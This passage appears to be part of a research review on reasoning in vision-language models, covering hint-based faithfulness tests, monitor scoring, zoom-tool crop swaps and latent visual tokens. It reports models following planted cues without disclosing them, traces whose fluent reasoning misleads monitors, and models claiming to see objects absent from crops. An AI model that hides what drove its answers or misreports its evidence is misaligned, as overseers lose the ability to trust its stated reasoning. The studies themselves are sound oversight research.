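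The effects of reasoning are most clearly uneven on video tasks. *TempCloze* (2026) asks models to identify the missing middle of a clip. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 14 points higher than the instruct version on alignment, which concerns timing, but 26 points lower on semantic questions and 38 points lower on questions about how events progress. The proprietary model Seed 1.8 gained five points on average from thinking.

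In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to label the faults in each reasoning trace, then counted how often a faulty trace still led to a right answer. On visual puzzles, this happened in 23.0% of faulty traces from thinking models and 8.4% of those from instruct models. On MathVista and the college-level MMMU, the rates were about equal. Thinking models may therefore gain on puzzles partly because they have room to correct mistakes.

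They also found that thinking models' traces contain much more hedging and self-correction. Traces that expressed uncertainty were correct 16 points less often in VLMs, while traces with well-calibrated confidence were correct 72 points more often. The 72-point figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o was shown the right answer when it judged whether the confidence was justified, and it may have been more lenient towards traces that ended correctly. When the researchers compared several traces for the same question, the advantage of well-calibrated confidence shrank to 19 points in thinking VLMs.

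### Invented details and longer traces

Reasoning can also add false details to an answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu et al., May 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, using five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. The reasoning models did worse at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Those that had supervised training before reinforcement learning did worse than those trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers call their conclusions about training data observational, since they didn't retrain any models, and every model came from one family.

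They also made models write shorter or longer traces, partly by adding a "length direction" to the models' internal states. Accuracy usually rose with length and then fell, and it peaked at longer lengths on mathematics than on hallucination tests. That supports matching the length to the task, but the method could produce some of the pattern. Pushing a model's internal states far toward shorter or longer traces is likely to disturb the model. The length direction came from comparing long traces with short ones, which probably belonged to questions of different difficulty.

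To combine the two abilities in one number, they measured reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H at several trace lengths, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, sorted the results by R and computed the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σᵢ ½ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ)(Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

A higher score is supposed to mean a better balance. The nine published scores lie between 0.46 and 0.63, which suggests that the rescaling was done separately for each model. If so, a model that improves at both perception and reasoning can get the same score as one that trades perception for reasoning. For example, if a model's rescaled reasoning scores at three lengths are 0, 0.5 and 1, the area is 0.5 whether its perception scores rise in step (0, 0.5, 1) or fall (1, 0.5, 0). The score also doesn't reflect overall accuracy. R1-OneVision-7B was more accurate than LLM-R1-3B at both perception and reasoning, but each scored 0.46.

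The length of a reasoning trace may matter less than what the model does in it. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* divides traces into ordinary steps and associative steps, in which the model moves from what is visible to what is likely. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three annotators checked them. Associative steps contained invented content about five times as often as ordinary ones.

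This is plausible, but the labels and the result aren't fully independent, because a sentence about an object looks associative when the object isn't in the picture. The case study also relied mainly on R1-Onevision-7B, the weakest of the eight reasoning models in Kancheti and colleagues' spatial tests.

A second experiment goes some way towards answering the objection. The researchers computed a "visual entropy" score from how the image tokens' internal states predict each word. The score was higher in associative steps. During those steps, they made high-scoring words less likely:

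new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−α × visual entropy)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Applying the penalty cut R1-Onevision's hallucination rate by 30%, so the score picks out words that tend to be false. The result doesn't establish that association causes the hallucinations.

### What else differs between the models

When a reasoning model and its starting model score differently, at least four things besides the use of the image could be responsible.

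A reasoning-tuned model and its starting model also differ in their training data. A model that has practised thousands of geometry problems may improve at geometry whether or not it writes a trace, and it may get worse at tasks it no longer practises. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the trace, researchers would have to train the starting model on the same questions with direct answers only.

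One model also writes longer traces than the other, which gives it more chances to make and correct mistakes. A long trace may also reach the length limit before the model gives an answer.

Changing the prompt can shift a score by as much as many of the effects under study. In the spatial tests, GThinker scored 62.5% with its training prompt and about three points less with a generic request to think. Sampling settings can matter too. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of counting, ran the thinking modes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 once each with random sampling, and warns that the numbers may vary between runs.

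The last difference is the format of the answer. When Zhang put neutral filler in the same turn as the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 9.3 points because its preference among the option letters shifted. Ending the filler's turn before the answer removed the loss.

A model can also have a format problem when its accuracy barely changes. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B from 35.1% to 41.8% and left Qwen3.5-9B almost unchanged. Kimi-VL-A3B fell only from 38.9% to 37.3%, but its thinking version got exactly the same score in every run, and its other figures match those of a model that always gives the same one of three possible answers.

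## Does the reasoning disclose what moved the answer?

A trace can improve a model's answers without showing what led to them. Researchers check for disclosure with hint tests like the text-only ones described earlier. They plant a cue that should not matter and, when it changes the answer, look for a mention of it in the trace. With a VLM, they can also put the cue in the image.

### Measuring what the cue does

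Suppose the toy shelf holds four red objects, and a line in the prompt attributes the answer "five" to a professor. The model answers the question ten times without the hint and says "five" once. It answers ten times with the hint and says "five" six times. The effect of the hint is:

total effect = P(hinted answer | hint present) − P(hinted answer | hint absent) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

The subtraction removes the answers the model would have given without the hint. Here, the hint accounts for at least 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83% of the hinted answers, or five of the six. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, the calculation doesn't show which of the six the hint caused.

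Someone then has to read the traces. Researchers usually give this job to another model, called a monitor, which judges from the trace whether the hint influenced the answer. Several studies score monitors with a formula from Guan and colleagues, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out in full:

monitor score = min(1, D ÷ R) × √(S₀ × S₁)

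When the hint is present, D is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and R is the share that the hint accounts for. S₀ is the share of traces the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when there is no hint, and S₁ is the same share when there is a hint but the model gives another answer. If the monitor flags four of the six "five" answers, the first term, D ÷ R, is 0.67 ÷ 0.83 = 0.80. If S₀ and S₁ are both 0.9, the score is 0.72.

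A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that always or never flags scores 0. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues give 0.25 as the score for random guessing, but this is correct only if the hint accounts for every hinted answer. If it accounts for half of them, a monitor that flips a coin gets the maximum on the first term and scores 0.5. This makes it hard to compare scores for strong and weak hints.

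### Which cues do models mention?

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) compared cues in the text with similar cues in the image, using 100 CV-Bench questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera.

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written over the picture |
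| Emphasis | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | Order of the options | Left-right arrangement of the objects |

Each question came in two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between them shows how much the cue matters. To rule out chance, the researchers looked at the pairs on which a model got only one version right:

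χ² = (a − b)² ÷ (a + b)

Here a counts the pairs the model got right only with the helpful cue, and b the pairs it got right only with the misleading one. If a is 30 and b is 5 out of 100 pairs, accuracy differs by 25 percentage points and χ² is 17.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers kept only the cues that passed this test for a given model, and calculated mention rates over the a pairs. GPT-4.1 classified each trace as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or not mentioning it. Only traces that relied on the cue counted as disclosure.

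They tested 12 VLMs from 2025 or earlier. Six were instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families. They classed two others, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, as reasoning models trained on written examples. The remaining four were reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: QVQ-72B, o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

In tests with worked examples in the prompt, the instruct models and the two models in the second group almost never disclosed a cue, however strongly it affected them. The reinforcement-trained models disclosed cues much more often and were less affected by them. Even these models disclosed image cues less often than text cues. They mentioned explicit hints more often than asterisks, and hardly ever mentioned box thickness or left-right position. They disclosed a cue more often when it pointed to the wrong answer. Giving them 25 worked examples in which the cue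 was always right didn't raise the disclosure rate.

The comparison between kinds of training is rough. The researchers did not read the original trace for three of the four reinforcement-trained models, because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and they had to prompt the Gemini models to write their reasoning into the answer. The study also didn't include the starting model of any of these four. The grouping of VLM-R1 is doubtful because its developers describe it as "R1-style", a label that normally refers to reinforcement learning.

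The difference between kinds of training nearly disappears when the cue occurs naturally. In Waterbirds, a set of land bird and water bird pictures, the background usually matches the bird but sometimes misleads. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right on 93% of the matching pictures and only 34% of the misleading ones. The six instruct models named the background as a reason in 71% of cases on average, compared with just over 80% for the four reinforcement-trained models. LLaVA-CoT had the highest rate, 94%. So an instruct model's reasoning can disclose what influenced its answer when the influence is a visible feature of the scene.

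In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to say whether a person's hair was blond. The suspected cue was gender, because most of the blond people in the set are women. Eleven of the 12 models never gave gender as a reason, and QVQ did so in 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that would be reasonable to use. A lake is fair evidence that a bird is a water bird, but gender is poor evidence of hair colour.

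That explanation fits, but the CelebA result may not involve concealment. The easy and hard groups contain different people, so the blond men may have hair that is harder to classify. VLM-R1 even did better on the group in which gender should have misled it (89% against 85%). The boxed-object questions are better evidence, because the same question appears with the cue pointing each way.

### Traces that argue for one answer and give another

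Some traces in the same study contradicted themselves, and Balasubramanian and colleagues call these inconsistent. In one, the model had to say whether a refrigerator or a door was closer to the camera. It wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and more distant and that the door was nearer the foreground. In the next sentence, it concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer" and chose it as the answer.

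When a trace contradicts the answer, it is direct evidence that a model can choose an answer its stated reasoning doesn't support. The researcher doesn't have to edit the text or infer anything from attention. The stated observations support the door, but the model chose the refrigerator, so something other than those observations must have determined the choice. The contradiction also gives a reader a reason to be suspicious, which a smooth rationalisation would not.

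Inconsistent traces were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, which suggests that the cue often caused the reversal. Some of these traces disclosed the cue's influence despite being inconsistent. In one, the model reasoned that a pillow had to be closer than a desk, then chose the desk and wrote that it was under instructions to follow the hint.

The "inconsistent" label also covers some less interesting failures. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to apply it to any sudden reversal and to any answer that didn't match its option letter. In the refrigerator example, the model reversed itself before the end of the trace, so its answer agreed with the last sentence of the trace but not with the evidence before it. The researchers suggest using inconsistency as a warning sign, but they didn't test this in practice, and inconsistency appeared less often with image cues, where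 a warning would be most useful.

The reasoning can also fail to match the answer when the answer is correct. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) began the thinking of five open reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a false statement about the picture. Many of the models' correct answers followed thinking that still endorsed the wrong option. The models that best withstood the false statement had the most mismatches, even on questions without the false statement.

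In those cases the separation protected the answer from bad text. For SpaceR, one of the sturdier models, the probability it gave the correct option under normal conditions predicted very well whether it would withstand the false start (0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For VLAA-Thinker the figure was only 0.611. SpaceR seems to have mostly kept the answer it already favoured, while VLAA-Thinker's answer depended more on the planted text.

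Zhao and colleagues also tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These closed models lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their answers matched their reasoning far more often. When a misleading caption came with the question, they often pointed out the conflict, though one reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the caption fit. The false-start comparison with open models is not quite fair, because the researchers couldn't write into the closed models' thinking and instead told them in the prompt to begin from the false statement. A false statement in a prompt may be easier to reject than one in the model's own thinking.

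### Was it the text or the picture?

With VLMs, a reader may also want to know whether the answer came from the text or the picture, a more general question than whether a particular hint mattered. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested this by adding a misleading hint to the prompt in the vision-only version of MathVerse, where the image contains the entire problem. Since nothing else in the prompt helped to solve the problem, a model that followed the hint was relying on text.

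The hints had four wordings: an attribution of the answer to a Stanford professor, a user's remark that "I reckon the answer is B", a line of debugging output that seemed to reveal which answer would earn a reward, and a statement that the model had bribed a staff member for the solution. The researchers used only problems that a model solved in more than half of ten attempts without a hint. The professor hint had more influence than the user hint, and the debugging line had the least.

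Two monitors, both run on Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the traces. The hint monitor saw the hint and judged whether it influenced the answer. The modality monitor, which was not told about any hint, judged whether the model had based its answer on the image.

The modality monitor scored higher on the instruct models (Qwen2.5-VL at 7 and 32 billion parameters), while the hint monitor scored higher on the thinking models (Qwen3-VL at 8 and 32 billion). Sánchez Villegas and colleagues explain that instruct models seldom mention the hint, but their short traces visibly fail to support the answer. Thinking models mention the hint more often, but surround it with so much fluent reasoning about the diagram that the answer appears to come from the picture.

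In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55 degrees, stated that this matched none of the options, and then gave the hinted answer, D (90 degrees), without mentioning the hint. The hint monitor classified the hint as ignored, while the modality monitor detected that the model's own work didn't support D.

In the second example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly derived a length of 2√3 from a diagram of a circle and confirmed it by a second method. It then wrote that the professor had said 6 and that it should follow the professor. The hint monitor flagged this, but the modality monitor classified the answer as grounded in the image.

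The second example is weak evidence that fluent reasoning hides reliance on text, because the model's reason for changing its answer is explicit in the trace. The modality monitor misapplied its instructions, which were to judge an answer ungrounded if it contradicted observations the model had drawn from the image.

A better monitor might therefore do better, and the researchers tried two others. InternVL3-38B detected hints about as well as Qwen3-VL-32B but was worse at the text-or-image judgment for every model. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on that judgment with the bribery hint and two of the models, scored about the same as Qwen3-VL-32B. These checks show that the difficulty isn't limited to one monitor, but a leading model might not have it, since GPT-5.4-mini is a small model.

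The difference between instruct and thinking models may also reflect model generation as well as training, because the instruct models came from the older Qwen2.5-VL family and the thinking models from Qwen3-VL. When the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, the hint monitor did better on the instruct models. They suggest that training on human preferences makes models less likely to state that they used a hint, and that removing the template weakens this effect.

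For most wordings, putting the hint in the image instead of the text made little difference to its influence or to the monitors' scores. The debugging line, however, had a clear effect in the image, but in the text it increased hinted answers on fewer than 10% of problems for most models, too few for a valid test. A similarly indirect hint, written as a comment in a program, behaved the same way, while a more explicit one worked in both the text and the image.

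Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models left image cues unmentioned more often than text cues. Their image cues included box thickness and position, which have no wording to repeat, and the rest of each question was in text. In the vision-only problems, the model already has to read everything from the picture, so it may treat another line of writing there the same way as a line in the prompt. Moving the hint also changes what the modality monitor's question means, because a model that follows words printed in a picture is using the image, but not the part that shows the problem.

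In ordinary use, nobody knows which irrelevant detail might have influenced the answer, so nobody can give a monitor the wording of a hint. The hint monitor's success with thinking models is therefore an upper limit on what to expect from someone reading traces without that knowledge. The modality monitor is closer to real conditions, though a reader would ask its question only if they already suspected a conflict between the text and the picture.

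### Naming a cue and following it anyway

A model that mentions a cue may still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond What They Say*, using pictures of coloured polygons. In one condition, marks in the picture pointed to a wrong colour. In a second, they added a text hint pointing to the same wrong colour. They counted only scenes that a model solved without cues.

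With the marks alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the endorsed colour in 44 of 50 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation mentioned no cue. With the text hint added, it chose the endorsed colour in 49 scenes, and in six of those its explanation mentioned no cue. Measuring only silent errors would therefore show an improvement, from 80% to 12% of scenes, although the model made more errors overall.

The explanations also gave an incomplete account of the cues. Of the 49 explanations that accompanied errors, 35 mentioned only the text hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. The marks alone had misled the model in 44 scenes, so many explanations probably left out a cue that influenced the answer. A study that checked only whether the trace mentions some cue would count most of these 49 explanations as full disclosure.

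Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help. When prompted to list its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from six silent errors to none in 40 polygon scenes, but it still made 39 errors. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors became more common in seven, less common in three, and stayed the same in two.

The same study includes small closed models from late 2026. The table gives results on the polygons with both cues present.

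| Model | Chose the endorsed wrong colour | Of these, mentioned neither cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49 of 50 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 of 48 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 of 33 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 of 18 | 11 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
| gpt-6-luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |

The closed models ran under different protocols, so the table does not rank them. It shows that current models still follow such cues, and that some do so without mentioning them. Disclosure also depends heavily on the task. On questions that compared art styles or the similarity of pictures, gpt-6-luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them, but it never followed them on photographs in which an object had been recoloured.

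These results don't settle how the leading closed models behave, because the models tested are the small versions in their families. Rahimiakbar and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to models with reasoning enabled. Cue tests can also examine disclosure only when a model follows the cue, so they provide the least evidence about the models that are hardest to mislead. On the recoloured photographs, claude-haiku-5-5 followed the cues in two of 49 cases and mentioned them both times, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it would disclose an influence.

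### What a missing mention can mean

A trace may omit a cue because the model had nothing it could report. A thicker box, for example, could make the question tokens attend slightly more to one object without the model representing the thickness in a form it could put into words. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't check whether their models could identify the marks when asked, so they can't distinguish a model that failed to detect a mark from one that detected it and left it out. The result is the same for someone relying on the trace, but better reporting could fix only the second problem.

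Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a trace has to leave things out because it compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. They sampled many traces from text-only models in which a hint had changed the answer, and calculated the probability that at least one trace in a batch mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and a professor's hint, the probability was close to 0.9 with 16 traces. For hints in metadata or visual markers, sampling more traces made little difference.

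This shows that the model can mention the professor, but not that any single trace is likely to. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, but a user who read only one trace would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention the hint. This result matters more for whether reasoning determines the answer. In the toy shelf example, a hint of "five" could lead the model to count the orange ball as red. The list would then produce the answer, and changing the list would change the answer. Such a trace would be causally faithful, although it doesn't show why the ball is on the list.

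Cue tests also provide little information about ordinary visual evidence, since a planted hint is never a good reason for an answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* instead removes an object from the picture, as described earlier. For traces written before the answer, the correlation between mentions of the object and the shift in the answer probabilities averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, so mentions were only a weak sign of what affected the answer. For explanations written after the answer, the correlation averaged 0.30 and 0.26.

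Some of that gap may be noise. In a control with Qwen3.5-9B, the image editor reproduced the picture without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, its preferred answer still changed in 8.0% of cases, compared with 13.8% when the object was removed. When it answered first and explained afterwards, the figures were 3.6% in the control and 9.4% with the object removed. Reasoning first made the answers less stable even when nothing relevant had changed. Shifts unrelated to the object would lower the correlation even if the trace described the evidence accurately.

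## Do zoom tools and generated images supply evidence the answer uses?

When a model writes "let me check the image again", a reader can't tell whether it did. Some models have a zoom tool that leaves a record. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and a program crops that part of the original picture, enlarges it, and returns it to the model as new image tokens. The log of the run records where the model zoomed and what it got back. In the toy shelf example, the log might contain an enlarged red cup followed by the answer "four".

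The log doesn't show that the answer depends on the crop. The model may have chosen four as its answer before it zoomed, and it still has the full image. But the crop comes from outside the model, so researchers can test this by substituting a different one without rewriting the model's text.

### Returning the wrong crop

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph to show the possible influences on the answer. One path runs directly from the image and question to the answer. A second runs from the tool call through the returned crop to the answer, which is how zooming is supposed to work. A third runs directly from the tool call to the answer. On this path, zooming makes the model more confident whatever the crop shows.

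They either switched the tool off, replaced every crop in a run, or replaced the crop from a single call. They tested six open models: four existing zoom models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme) and the instruct versions of Qwen3-VL at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Closed models such as o3 don't let outsiders replace a crop, so the results may not apply to them.

The table shows the first two interventions on the 191 questions of V\*, a test of fine visual detail. The replacement crops came from random places in the same picture. With the tool off, the models could still write a reasoning trace.

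| Model | Tool off | Tool on | Tool on, random crops | Runs that used up all 12 calls | Calls per question, normal → random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
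| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 2.1 → 9.1 |

The tool added at most seven points on V\*. Its effect varied more on other tests. It raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 21.3 points on VisualProbe, a set of visual search questions, and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's by 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite.

DeepEyes zoomed about once per question, and its accuracy was the same regardless of what the zoom tool returned. Thyme's accuracy seems equally unaffected, but it averaged only one tool call for every ten questions, so returning random crops could hardly have changed its score.

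Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models often detected that the crop was not the one they had requested, and requested another. On one question about what a glove was made of, Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, then tried another box. DeepEyes, given random noise instead of a crop of the same glove, described a smooth blue glove and answered "rubber".

A run that uses up its calls without giving an answer counts as wrong, so part of the collapse comes from models that kept making calls instead of answering. To remove that effect, Wang and colleagues repeated the test but required models to answer as soon as they reached the limit. Accuracy recovered to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3. They conclude that the models had lost useful visual evidence.

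Losing the evidence from correct crops can explain only a small part of the remaining drop. If random crops had only removed the benefit of zooming, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy should have fallen to about 84%, its score with the tool off. It fell 11 points below that, and Mini-o3 fell 46 points below its own tool-off score. Most of the drop therefore came from the wrong crops themselves or from the repeated searching they triggered. These models evidently process what the tool returns, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a correct crop normally helps them.

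Accuracy also depends on the kind of wrong crop. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned plain black rectangles, twice its score with random crops. In one example with black rectangles, the model apologised for a technical problem and answered from the original picture. A random crop looks like a real result, so it is a weaker signal to stop relying on the tool.

### What a single crop contributes

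For the third intervention, the researchers measure the effect of one crop with an answer readout, comparing the correct option with the most likely wrong one:

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

They take this gap before the call, after the call with the requested crop, and after the same call with a random crop. The visual evidence gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

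VEG = (g_requested − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_requested − g_random

Suppose that before zooming in on the cup, the model gives "four" a probability of 0.50 and "five" 0.30, so the gap is 0.20. With the requested crop, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.10, a gap of 0.70. With a random crop, they become 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The requested crop raised the gap by 0.50 and the random crop raised it by 0.15, so the visual evidence gain is the difference, 0.35.

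The researchers averaged each gain over three random crops. They report these results for V\*, counting a gain of less than 0.01 in either direction as near zero:

| Model | Rise in gap, requested crop | Rise in gap, random crop | Mean VEG | Calls with near-zero VEG | Calls made when g was already above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 81% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 56% | 64% |
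| Mini-o3 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 29% | 21% |

For DeepEyes, a random crop raised the gap almost as much as the crop the model requested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tool call itself. Part of the increase may come from the readout, because the first reading forces the model to answer just as it was about to zoom. The subtraction avoids this problem because it compares two readings taken after the call.

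When a model is already confident, with a gap of 0.97 for example, even a perfect crop can add only 0.03. This explains most of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls with near-zero gain. Its average gain was about zero when the gap was above 0.95 before the call, and 0.55 otherwise.

DeepEyes mostly made little use of its crops, even when it was not already confident and they could have helped. Among first calls made when the gap was 0.95 or less, 74% of DeepEyes's calls had near-zero gain, compared with 17% for Mini-o3 and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

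A crop can also make an answer worse. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, the average gain was −0.20, meaning that its own crops moved it further from the right answer than random crops would have.

In most calls, swapping one crop barely changed the answer Qwen3-VL-8B would have given at that moment. This single-call result seems to conflict with the model's collapse when every crop was random, but the readout doesn't let the model continue. When it can continue, it keeps searching after a wrong crop, and it can then abandon an answer it already had or run out of calls.

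The researchers then sorted whole runs into groups. They call a run calibrated if the model was not already confident, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time. Only 21% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs were calibrated, but they accounted for 7.6 points of accuracy, more than the tool's net benefit of 6.9 points. The share of calibrated runs was 45% for Mini-o3 and 8% for DeepEyes.

The benefit is concentrated in this group partly because of how the group is defined. The gain is measured towards the correct answer, so a run can count as calibrated only if a crop made the correct answer more likely. The timing of the model's final answer is more persuasive evidence because it doesn't depend on the gain. The model stated its final answer before zooming in on the image in about 28% of calibrated runs, compared with about 58% of runs where it was already confident or no crop helped.

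### Does training teach models to zoom, or to see?

Training a model with reinforcement learning to use a zoom tool raises its scores with the tool, but it could also improve the model's ability to answer without zooming. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated these effects by testing each of 21 checkpoints with and without the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which had.

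Suppose training raises accuracy from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 52% to 65% with it. Of the 13-point rise with the tool, 10 points also appear without it, and the other three come from the tool's advantage growing from two points to five. The researchers add up the sizes of both kinds of change over all the checkpoints:

tool share = change in the tool's advantage ÷ (change in accuracy without the tool + change in the tool's advantage)

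In the example, the share at that checkpoint is 3 ÷ 13 = 0.23. Over all of training, the share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL.

The formula behind these figures ignores whether a change is positive or negative. In Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank during training as accuracy without the tool caught up, so the 0.22 doesn't mean that better zooming produced a fifth of the improvement.

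A control experiment supports the view that most of the improvement was general. After the same training with no tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% without the tool, compared with 63.6% after training with it. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively.

Ma and colleagues also counted how often zooming corrected an answer the model got wrong without the tool, and how often it introduced an error on a question the model otherwise got right. Corrections declined during training in Qwen3-VL, while in Qwen2.5-VL they rose early and then levelled off. Introduced errors declined in both models. Qwen2.5-VL had initially done worse with the tool than without it (42.2% against 48.4%), so much of its progress consisted of the tool no longer hurting its accuracy. They conclude that the models learned to coexist with the tool more than to master it.

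That judgment may be slightly harsh. As a model gets better at answering without the tool, there are fewer mistakes for zooming to correct, and those that remain are harder. Zooming became much more successful on the questions each model had failed at the start. It improved little on the questions the model still couldn't answer without the tool, but these are by definition the ones that the model's other improvements hadn't fixed either.

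The researchers examined some of these persistent failures by hand in Qwen2.5-VL. In 99 of them, the model had zoomed. It cropped the wrong place in 52 of those cases, and in another 37 the crop contained enough evidence for a person to answer correctly. Models can evidently zoom too little as well as too much, since Qwen2.5-VL should have zoomed in 82 of 100 failures where it hadn't.

When zooming corrected a wrong answer, two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro agreed that the crop matched human logic in 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL and 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL. They judged only whether the crops were plausible. Nobody replaced the crops in those runs to test whether the answers depended on them.

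### Reporting things that are not in the crop

If a model uses a crop, what it writes next should at least reflect whether the crop shows the right object. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on V\* by replacing the first crop in each run with one that either contains the target object or misses it, then checking what the model writes next. FaithTwI, the paper's own model, is also trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

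| Model | Claimed to see the target when it was absent | Claimed not to see the target when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes almost always reported seeing the target, which fits with random crops having little effect on it. CodeV made the opposite mistake of failing to report targets that were visible, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming into the right place. The two models' normal accuracy on V\* was nearly the same (85.6% and 84.8%), so what they write about the first crop can't determine most of their answers. In one example, CodeV denied seeing the target in a crop that showed it, zoomed again and answered correctly.

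Zhao and colleagues call a model faithful if its text agrees with the crop, which is visual rather than causal faithfulness.

They repeated DeepEyes' training to see how the false sightings develop. The rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%, while accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suspect that the training questions cause this. If a model can answer a question from the whole picture, it gets the reward whether or not it reads the crop, and as it improves, it can answer more questions this way.

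To fix this, they trained on questions about small objects, keeping only those where supplying the correct crop made the current model more accurate. They also gave a bonus for answering correctly without zooming when the model could do so reliably. On HR-Bench 8K, a test with very high-resolution pictures, FaithTwI scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, so the tool now helped.

The paper's ablations suggest that false sightings fell because of the 1,000 worked examples the model studied before reinforcement learning, rather than the question selection and the bonus. Without the question selection and the bonus, the model still judged 91.9% of crops correctly, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Without the worked examples, false sightings rose to 96.3%. Some of those examples show a model recovering from a crop that missed its target. The model seems to have needed examples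 of how to respond to a bad crop, in addition to questions on which zooming helps.

Selection more clearly affected whether the model zoomed at all. When the researchers removed selection but kept the bonus, tool use fell below 1% and accuracy on HR-Bench 8K dropped to 71.5%.

### Internal visual tokens

Other models are designed to represent an image internally, without using a tool. Partway through the trace, the model stops writing words and produces a short run of vectors, often between six and twelve, which it then takes as input. Developers train these vectors to resemble the encoding of a helpful image, such as a crop of the relevant area. People can't read the vectors, so the only way to find out what they contribute is to change them and see how the answer changes.

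In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every latent token in a model called Monet with the same fixed vector for every question. Accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* and from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench 4K. In a second model, Mirage, they replaced the tokens with random noise, and accuracy on a route-planning task went from 77.0% to 76.2%.

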